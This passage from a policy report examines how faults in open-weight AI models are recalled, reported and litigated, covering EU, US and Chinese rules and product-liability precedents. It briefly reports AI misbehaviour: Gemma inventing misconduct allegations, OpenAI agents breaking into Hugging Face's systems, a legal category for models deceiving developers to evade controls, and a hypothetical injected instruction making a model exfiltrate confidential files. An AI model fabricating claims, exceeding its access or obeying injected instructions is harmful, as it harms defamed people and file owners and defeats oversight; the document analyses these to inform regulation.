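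Delisting a model is the most visible measure, but it can be the least useful on its own. Deleting the model's page also removes the natural place for a warning, the record of affected versions and the hash that would let a firm recognise its copy. It would be better to block the download but keep the page up, with a description of the fault and a link to the corrected version.

### Gemma leaves AI Studio

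In autumn 2025, Google's open-weight model Gemma invented allegations of sexual misconduct against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The headline of the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), makes the removal sound like a complete withdrawal.

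Google said that people who weren't developers had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions. "We never intended this," the company wrote on X, in a statement quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*. Removing the model from AI Studio addresses that problem, because someone who only wants to ask a question is unlikely to download weights or write software. But it doesn't help someone who asks the same question of a chatbot that another company built on Gemma.

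Blackburn made this objection in a letter to Google's chief executive on 21 November. According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Google had acknowledged that developers still had full access to Gemma. She also wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. No public register can confirm that number, but her basic point is right, since the change to AI Studio couldn't affect any of those applications.

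The letter's other claims are weaker. It describes Gemma as "downloaded by more than 200 million people", but download counts include repeat downloads and automated requests. It also argues that Google could have prevented the false allegations, because Google's closed model Gemini didn't produce them when asked the same question. That is evidence that a Google product can avoid this failure, but it doesn't show whether the difference came from Gemini's weights or from filters around Gemini. A difference in the weights might suggest a way to train a better Gemma, whereas a downloaded model wouldn't have the filters.

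Blackburn also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that with Gemini, but with Gemma it could only stop new downloads from its own pages and ask everyone who had a copy to stop using it. A more practical request would have been that Google publish the questions that triggered the false allegations and how often each version of Gemma made those allegations, so that product makers could test their own software.

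### Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses its page

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator that the American company Runway put on Hugging Face in 2022. It became one of the most popular starting points for other image models. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the collection the model's training images came from, contained links to sexual images of children. Runway deleted the model's Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024 without publicly explaining why.

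The deletion didn't remove the model from circulation. Other users had complete copies, and one copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account stable-diffusion-v1-5, with a note that it was a mirror not connected to Runway. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working on new machines, but their programmers could fix them by changing the download address. Machines that had already saved the file could keep using it.

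This had the disadvantages of a recall with few of the benefits. People who depended on the page had to find a replacement quickly, and the obvious one was the same weights from someone else. If Runway had a safety concern, product makers didn't learn what it was or how to test for it.

### When a different model takes the old name

Deleting a model can create a new danger if somebody else can reuse its name. Hugging Face addresses usually combine an account name and a model name, such as "m-lab/m-8b", and many programs download whatever is at that address when someone installs or restarts them.

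Suppose M-Lab, the developer of M-8B, closes its account. If the platform lets a stranger register the name "m-lab", the stranger can upload another model as "m-8b", and the next hospital to install the letter program would receive that model. If it has M-8B's architecture and file format, the program will probably load it without an error message. The firm's documents would still name M-8B, and an investigator who relied on the name would test the wrong model.

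A US rule prohibits reassigning medical device identifiers. A hosting platform could similarly retire the name of any deleted account or model permanently. Product makers can protect themselves against reused names by specifying the exact version they want and checking the file's hash before loading it, or by keeping their own copy.

This protection also delays corrections. A program that always fetches the latest file from M-Lab's page would get a corrected M-8B automatically, much as ChatGPT users got the old GPT-4o back, but a program that accepts only one hash would reject the correction until the firm changed its settings. For medical software, rejecting it is still safer, because the firm should test any new weights before patients depend on them. But the firm then has to keep track of the developer's warnings, because its product will keep using the old weights until the firm acts.

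### How many products get corrected

Suppose 1,000 products contain M-8B and its developer releases a corrected version. Suppose also that 60% of the products list M-8B in a bill of materials, the developer's notice reaches 80% of those products' makers, and 70% of the makers it reaches install the correction.

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 336

Only about a third of the products are corrected, although each step works more than half the time. Of the other 664, 400 go uncorrected because they don't list the model, 120 because the notice doesn't arrive, and 144 because the maker doesn't act.

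| Step improved | Corrected after a 10-point improvement | Corrected if the step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the model (60%) | 392 | 560 |
| Reaching the maker (80%) | 378 | 420 |
| Persuading the maker to act (70%) | 384 | 480 |

Listing is the best step to improve here because it is the weakest. Improving it by ten points would add 56 products to the total, compared with 42 for the same improvement in delivering notices. Better lists would also help with every later fault, whereas a campaign to persuade makers to act would have to be repeated for each one. If products listed their model only as often as Hugging Face models name their parent (25.8% of the time), the total would fall to about 144.

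The best choice also depends on how hard each improvement is to make. If raising the listing rate by ten points required a new law and raising the action rate by ten points required a few hundred phone calls, the developer should start with the phone calls. A public warning could also help, because some of the 400 makers that don't list M-8B still know they use it. If the warning reached a quarter of the 400 and 70% of those acted, it would add 70 corrected products, more than any of the ten-point improvements. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent cases where other methods seem inadequate, which would be common for open-weight models.

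Counting products can also hide how many people remain at risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 products have 80% of the users. If the developer contacts those 50 makers personally and 45 install the correction, while the other products are corrected at the usual rate of 33.6%, the number of corrected products rises only from 336 to about 364. But the share of users with a corrected product rises from about 34% to 79%. In the Takata recalls, vehicles were similarly divided into 12 groups by risk, and the most dangerous came first.

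### Why derivatives keep the fault

Releasing a corrected base model doesn't change the models people have already made from it. When the software firm fine-tuned M-8B, it created a separate file with its own weights, so to benefit from the correction it has to fine-tune again from the new version.

The difficulty of rebuilding a derivative model on the corrected weights depends on how it was made. Someone who quantized the original can run the conversion again, often within hours, and someone who merged several models has to repeat the merge. An adapter can be attached to the corrected base model, but it was trained to work with the old weights and may behave differently with the new ones. A firm that fine-tuned the model has to repeat the training, which requires the original data and settings. If the firm trained on patients' notes and has since deleted them for privacy reasons, it may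 have to collect new ones.

Long chains of derivatives delay a correction. The software firm in the example started from the volunteer's quantized version, so it has to wait for the volunteer, find another quantized copy or do the conversion itself. If each generation took a month and had to wait for the one before, the last generation in a five-generation family tree, like that of IBM's Granite 3.1, would get the correction four months after the first. If a model in the middle were abandoned, the correction would not reach any of the models derived from it.

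The computing needed to fine-tune again can cost very little. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of medical notes would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in less than two hours, which costs about $5 at $3 an hour.

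The developer's own correction could cost far more. Further training may fix some faults, but Casper and colleagues warn that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. They also note that problems with training data may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer might then have to start again. By the same rule of thumb, training the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million.

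Testing costs the software firm more than retraining. To be 95% confident that the corrected program gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong, the firm would need about 3,000 letters in a row without a wrong dose. If a clinician takes two minutes to check each letter and costs $100 an hour, the test takes 100 hours and costs $10,000, about 2,000 times as much as the retraining. Software could check the doses more cheaply by comparing them with known answers, but the firm also has to look for new faults from the retraining. When Mesolitica fine-tuned Whisper turbo to invent less text, the model's error rate on clear English tripled.

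A small firm with a few hospital customers might reasonably decide to keep the old weights and add a filter. The developer could reduce the work of a full correction by publishing its test inputs and the right answers with the corrected weights, so that 1,000 product makers don't each have to write their own tests.

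## What laws already require of developers, product makers and deployers

Some laws require companies to document their AI models, watch for failures and report serious harm, but these laws mostly cover the largest models and the riskiest products. A mid-sized open-weight model can be used in hundreds of products without anyone being legally required to check whether failures in those products are linked. Developers that publish test inputs with their corrected weights usually do so voluntarily.

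### What developers must document in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and another for the products built on them. The Act is easy to misread because it uses the word "provider" for both developers and product makers.

The European Commission's *Article 53* currently requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The developer must also give product makers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If a developer knew that its model misread decimal points, a product maker should be able to learn this from the documentation.

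Many open-weight developers are exempt from both duties. The exemption covers models with a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and share them, as long as the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Qwen models under Apache-2.0 would probably qualify. A model probably wouldn't qualify if its licence forbids certain uses, as Google's Gemma licence has done, even if anyone can download it. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and cooperate with the authorities.

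The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. A rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so training the invented model M-8B on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, about 7% of the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the threshold. Some very large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts in this estimate. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion for each token would reach only 27% of the threshold with the same amount of text.

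The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many products a fault could reach. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, based partly on how widely businesses use it. The Act presumes a large reach when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But people can download most open-weight models without registering, so it would be hard to count their business users.

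### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers of systemic-risk models must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The details are in Commitment 9 of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

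The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that other developers can sign the chapter and choose which of their models it covers. This is the simplest way for the developer of a popular open-weight model below the threshold to take on the duties.

A developer that signs must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must also consider methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and monitoring public forums and software repositories. These sources are particularly useful for open-weight models because the developer can check them without access to anyone's logs.

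The developer must also make it easier for other people to report incidents, including those who modify the model, build products on it or use those products, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". That qualification weakens the commitment, and an open-weight developer may not know whom to tell. It could put the address of its reporting form on the model page and in a file that people download with the weights, so that the address may stay with copies of the model.

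The first report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. A root-cause analysis comes later, with the inputs that led to the harmful output and any related patterns, including near misses. If the developer doesn't have some of this information yet, it must record that in the report. For an incident in someone else's product, the developer would usually have to get the inputs from the product maker.

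The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the developer can put them in one report. Combining them would be useful for an inherited fault, because the AI Office would see the related cases together. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

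The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer stops making the model available. People usually stop using a closed model at that point, but they can keep using copies of an open one, as they did after Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Under this definition, a developer's monitoring of an open model could end while people are still using it.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

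### What product makers and deployers must report

Separate rules apply to makers of "high-risk" products, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the maker must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. The table lists these harms and compares the reporting deadlines with those in the Code.

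| Harm | Developer, under the Code | Product maker, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |
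| The time limit runs from when | The developer learns that its model was involved | The product maker or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident |

The last row matters most for open-weight models. A product maker usually learns about an incident from a customer, but the developer may never learn that its model was involved, in which case its time limit never starts.

After reporting, the product maker must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the product in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. A firm that replaces faulty weights should therefore keep the old ones, which investigators would also need for a replay test.

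Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer such as a school that discovers a serious incident must tell the product maker first and then the authorities. A guide from Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, gives the same order. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the developer of the base model, and Article 73 doesn't require the report to name the model.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the EU's device rules already require manufacturers to report physical harm. Reports of a wrong dose and an unfair school rejection could therefore go to different authorities under different laws, even if the same model caused both.

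### The postponed dates

Most of these product rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and school admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to until those dates.

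Older products may stay exempt for longer. A maker that sells the first unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Makers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The rule on significant changes could discourage makers from fixing faults. Suppose a private school's admissions software was on sale before December 2027 and runs on a faulty model. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, doing so would subject the maker to all the new duties, which it could avoid by keeping the faulty model. The Commission could remove this incentive by stating that a safety correction doesn't count as a significant change.

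### When someone who modifies a model takes on its duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes responsible for a high-risk product it didn't originally make if it puts its own name on the product, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A firm might do the last of these by turning a general writing assistant into a program that marks exams.

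The original maker must then help the new maker. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help has explicitly included telling the new maker about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. The original maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk one. The rule is about complete AI systems, so a developer that releases only weights might not have these duties.

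Another part of Article 25 could matter more for open-weight models. It requires the maker of a high-risk product to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for the product, specifying the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. So a developer that doesn't have to write documentation for product makers in general might still need an agreement with each maker of a high-risk product that uses its model.

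It is unclear how this rule would work for a model that thousands of firms download without contacting the developer. A standard open-source licence is a written agreement of a sort, but it doesn't provide test access or information about faults. If the authorities required more, the developer would gain a list of the high-risk products that contain its model, which it would need for a recall. Some developers might refuse to sign, and small firms might then have to pay for a hosted model. The Digital Omnibus also made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

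A model developer's duties pass to someone else much less often than a product maker's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who fine-tune a model take on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025 generally applies these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

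The software firm in the discharge-letter example is far below this threshold. It fine-tuned M-8B on 50 million tokens, and it would need to train on about 5 trillion to pass the threshold, since the developer trained the model on 15 trillion. Cursor would pass it easily, because its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the original training of Kimi K2.5.

Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has changed a model's abilities, but it poorly indicates whether they have introduced a fault. Quantizing a model takes very little computing, so a volunteer who does it badly doesn't become responsible for the model under this test, even if the new version gets doses wrong and thousands of firms download it.

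### Security flaws and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any security flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident that affects the product. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

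The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour report. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

The rule that would help most with shared faults is in Article 13, which requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is open-source. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code. Both requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, later than the reporting rules.

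If model weights count as a component under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a product maker that found a security flaw in M-8B would have to tell the developer. The AI Act's incident rules don't require this. But the CRA's duty covers only vulnerabilities, which it defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt that makes a model reveal confidential data could qualify, whereas a tendency to misread decimal points wouldn't. The CRA also excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device regulations.

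### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define these incidents in the same way and that three of the four categories require actual harm.

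Those three categories cover stolen or tampered weights, loss of control over a model, and catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

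SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 140 times as many as were used to train M-8B. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

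None of the definitions requires the harm to happen in the developer's own product, so a catastrophe caused by another firm's product could in principle count. But a fault inherited from the model that injures one patient at a time is very unlikely to qualify. A product maker or hospital that only uses someone else's model has no duty to report under these laws.

Even dramatic incidents may not qualify. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 but weren't known to have injured anyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that it was unclear whether the break-in met all the conditions of the fourth category. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) reports that OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the break-in, and argues that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

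Congress hasn't passed a general law on reporting AI incidents. As of 4 December 2026, its members had made three major proposals for advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from the SAFE reporting exchange. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

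### China's reporting rules

China's rules matter for tracing faults because Chinese developers release many of the most popular base models. The Future of Life Institute describes two sets of rules from 2023 that apply to companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must promptly remove unlawful content, retrain its model where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. The other set, on deepfakes and similar content, requires companies to keep records and report illegal or harmful material.

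The Interim Measures' duty to retrain is unusual, since most reporting laws let the company choose how to correct a problem. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. If a German hospital's software runs on downloaded Qwen weights and gets a dose wrong, Alibaba wouldn't ordinarily have to report it under these rules. A wrong dose also isn't the kind of unlawful content the rules were written to address.

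| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does harm in another firm's product count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of systemic-risk models | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk products | Serious incident linked to the product | 2 to 15 days | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | No, but makers must tell a component's maintainer about flaws from December 2027 |
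| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Possibly, but the threshold is very high |
| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI services to the public | Unlawful content | No set number of days | Generally no |

### Rules that wait for confirmed harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant to. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules from finance, public health and other fields. It then applies the criteria to ten incidents and varies some details to see when the result changes.

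Using their own criteria, the researchers marked five of the ten incidents for escalation and two for an alert, and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. The researchers compared the wording of the AI Act and SB 53 with what they had learned, but didn't test the incidents against either law.

Their main criticism is that both laws usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer might see its model help someone design a weapon but never learn whether that person built it. If only injuries must be reported, the developer may have nothing to report until it is too late to prevent one. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

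The developer of an open-weight model often can't see dangerous outputs, so a rule that requires reports before harm occurs would have to cover product makers and deployers too. If an AI product recommends a tenfold overdose and a nurse catches it in time, the AI Act doesn't require a report, because the malfunction hasn't led to any of the listed harms. US medical device rules are stricter because they can cover near misses like this one.

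Gomez and colleagues also criticise the laws for assessing each incident separately. In one of their cases, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might count as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. The case met the criteria only because they allowed related incidents to be assessed together. EU rules for banks already require firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause.

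That rule would suit faults that products inherit from a shared model, but it is easier for banks to follow. Each bank has all the records of its own incidents, while reports about a shared model would be spread across many product makers.

The study is better at identifying gaps in the rules than at showing how often the rules fail to cover an incident. Ten incidents are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers acknowledge that other people might have judged some cases differently. One result is hard to follow. The criteria require a severity of at least 4 out of 5 to escalate the images on the basis of harm, but the paper reports that this case didn't reach 4 in any single category of harm.

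Requiring reports before harm occurs could also produce the flood of poor reports that Gailmard and colleagues warn about. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate reports for only a few very dangerous events, such as help with weapons or the theft of a model's weights. For continuing, widespread harms, they suggest setting a baseline rate and requiring a report when the rate rises well above it.

### One fault in three products

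Suppose M-Lab, the fictional developer of M-8B, also releases M-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache-2.0. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is 27% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 2.7% of California's threshold. M-30B sometimes leaves out the word "not" when it summarises a document.

Three European firms build products on the same open-weight model. One sells a medical device that summarises patients' records and suggests drugs. A record states that a patient should not have penicillin, but the summary leaves out "not", and the patient ends up in intensive care. Another firm sells software that summarises contracts. A summary wrongly informs a tenant's lawyer that the tenant may sublet a flat, and the landlord sues. The third sells admissions software to schools, and a child loses a place because the software wrongly reports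 that another school had expelled her.

The table gives the reporting duties under EU law, assuming that none of the products is exempt because of its age.

| Who tells whom | Medical device | Contract software | Admissions software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tells product maker | Required from August 2028 | No duty | From December 2027, if it is a serious incident |
| Product maker tells authorities | Required now, under device rules | No duty | From December 2027, if it is a serious incident |
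| Product maker tells M-Lab | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| M-Lab tells authorities | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| M-Lab tells product maker about the fault | Possibly, under a written agreement from August 2028 | No duty | Possibly, under a written agreement from December 2027 |

The firm that makes the contract software has no duty to report the error to a regulator, because the AI Act treats legal software as high-risk mainly when courts use it, and this product is for private lawyers. The lawyer would probably complain to the firm, and product liability law may give the firm a reason to act.

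Even the admissions case is uncertain. The child wasn't physically hurt, so the error would have to breach a law that protects fundamental rights. That might be easy to show if the program made the mistake more often for children from one ethnic group. But if it dropped "not" at random, the maker could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report. Gomez and colleagues criticise this part of the AI Act because a company can't easily test whether an incident meets the definition.

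So at most two of the three errors would be reported to a regulator, and neither report would have to mention M-30B. The penicillin case would go to the device regulator, and the admissions case would go to the authority that enforces the AI Act. National authorities must pass AI Act reports to the Commission, but the penicillin case would be reported under the device rules.

If M-30B were large enough to count as a systemic risk, M-Lab would have to report the penicillin case to the AI Office once it learned of its model's role, even though another firm made the device. It would have 15 days to do so under the Code. It would also lose the open-source exemption and have to give product makers documentation on the model's limitations. But the device maker wouldn't have to tell M-Lab about the patient. M-Lab might find out only from a news story or an incident database, and only if someone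 had identified the model.

The duties would be almost reversed if the fault were a security flaw. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document could make M-30B send confidential files to an attacker, and criminals were already exploiting this flaw. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the contract and admissions software, the makers of those products would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027, they would also have to tell M-Lab, if the model counts as a component. The Act does not cover the medical device, so it would not require the device's maker to tell M-Lab about the flaw.

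## Who should bear the duty to monitor and warn

If M-Lab learned that its model drops the word "not", the reporting laws usually wouldn't require it to tell anyone. But people hurt by a product can sue, and a court may then have to decide which company should have warned them. The risk of losing such a case gives companies a reason to monitor and warn even where no regulator requires it.

### Warnings after a sale

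In the United States, most of this law comes from state courts. Many of them draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 10 covers the duty to warn after a sale, which can exist even if the product wasn't defective when it was sold. A seller can be liable if a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which depends on four conditions:

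1. The seller is aware of a substantial risk of harm from the product, or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of one at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had provided only one warning about riding on the back, and it was on the dashboard.

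Jenks's side argued that Textron knew of the danger, citing a national injury database and a 2003 letter from the family of someone who had died in a similar fall. They also argued that Textron could have sent a warning because it knew which dealer owned the car. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognise the duty and allowed Jenks's side to present this evidence at trial, but it didn't decide whether Textron was liable.

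A public database of AI incidents could similarly help show that M-Lab should have known about a fault. The second condition would be much harder to meet, because M-Lab doesn't know who has copies of its weights. If it asked people for an email address before they downloaded the model, it could warn them more easily, but it would find it harder to argue that it had no duty to do so. The rule could therefore discourage developers from keeping records that would help in a recall.

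Lawyers have long argued over the duty to warn after a sale. *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), an article by the law firm Wilson Elser, reports that opponents stress how hard it is to find the owners of a product that changes hands often, while supporters reply that the manufacturer has the best access to information about new defects. Ross's *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (2003) reports that even the two professors who led the drafting of the Restatement called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

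### When the model is a component

Section 5 of the Restatement limits the liability of companies that supply parts for other companies' products. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), which concerned a factory worker whose hand was crushed in a metal press. Komatsu had made the press, but another company had designed the production line's layout, which put a robot in the path of the press's safety beam. The factory therefore had to switch the beam off.

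Under section 5, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in building the component into the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. If liability went further, every supplier would have to hire experts to check its customers' designs.

If M-8B's weights cause it to misread decimal points, M-Lab could be liable for a wrong dose in the software firm's letter program. If the firm's own prompt specifies the wrong unit, M-Lab wouldn't be liable unless it had helped design the program. A replay test would help a court tell these cases apart. Technical advice about a component doesn't by itself count as substantial participation, so M-Lab could answer the firm's questions without becoming responsible for the whole program.

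It is less clear when a general-purpose model is "defective in itself", because the same error rate can be harmless in one product and deadly in another.

A component supplier's duty to warn is also limited, generally to the risks of the component itself, as Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* explains. M-Lab would therefore have to warn about misread decimal points but not about every way a hospital program could go wrong.

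In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered the reverse question, whether a product maker must warn about a part that somebody else adds. Two Navy veterans developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. The defendants made pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work properly, but they often delivered them without it, and the Navy added it later. The companies that made the asbestos parts had gone bankrupt.

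The court ruled by six votes to three that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to think users will realise this. It rejected a broader rule covering every combination a manufacturer could foresee, because users would get too many warnings.

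The software firm might sell its letter program without a model and tell hospitals to download M-8B themselves. Under the court's reasoning, the firm would still have to warn the hospitals if it knew that M-8B made the program dangerous. The ruling applies only to maritime law, but other courts could find its reasoning persuasive.

The court also observed that the product maker, which knows how the finished product will be used, is often better placed to warn than the parts maker. But the software firm can warn about a fault in M-8B only if it knows or has reason to suspect it exists, and it may depend on M-Lab for that information. The court left open whether a parts maker might sometimes have a duty to warn too.

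### Warnings on copied drugs

Generic drugs raise a similar problem, because one company writes the warning label and other companies sell copies of the drug. The US Supreme Court case *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) involved two women who developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic version of Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. They sued the generic manufacturers for not strengthening the warning.

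The court ruled against them by five votes to four. Federal law required the generic label to match the brand-name one, so the generic manufacturers couldn't legally have added the warning on their own. The women had received only the generic drug, so they also had no ordinary claim against the brand-name company for selling them a faulty product.

The California Supreme Court's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017) gave some patients in this position a way to sue. A pregnant woman took generic terbutaline in 2007 to prevent early labour, and her twins later developed autism. The family alleged that Novartis, which had made the brand-name version until 2001, knew or should have known about a risk to the fetal brain and left it off the label. The court allowed the claim to proceed even though Novartis hadn't made the pills. Because the case was at an early stage, the court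 assumed the family's allegations were true.

The court gave several reasons. Novartis could foresee that generic manufacturers would copy any flaw in its label, since the law required them to. While Novartis owned the brand, only it could strengthen the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval. Once generics take most of the market (about 94% of prescriptions are filled with a generic when one exists), a brand-name company has less commercial incentive to keep the label up to date, and the threat of lawsuits would restore that incentive.

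| | Generic drugs | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add a warning | The brand-name company, without waiting for approval | Anyone who publishes a copy or sells a product |
| How similar the copy is | Equivalent by law | Anything from identical to heavily retrained |
| What the original maker earns from copies | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

The software firm couldn't use the generic drug manufacturers' defence, because no law stops it from adding its own warning. M-Lab has a better defence than Novartis did, since it doesn't control what others write about their copies. The argument about incentives applies to both M-Lab and Novartis. M-Lab earns nothing from the letter program, so it has little commercial reason to keep investigating faults in it.

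The California court also reasoned that the new duty would add no burden, because brand-name companies already had to keep their labels up to date. M-Lab has no similar duty, so a court would have to weigh the burden of monitoring.

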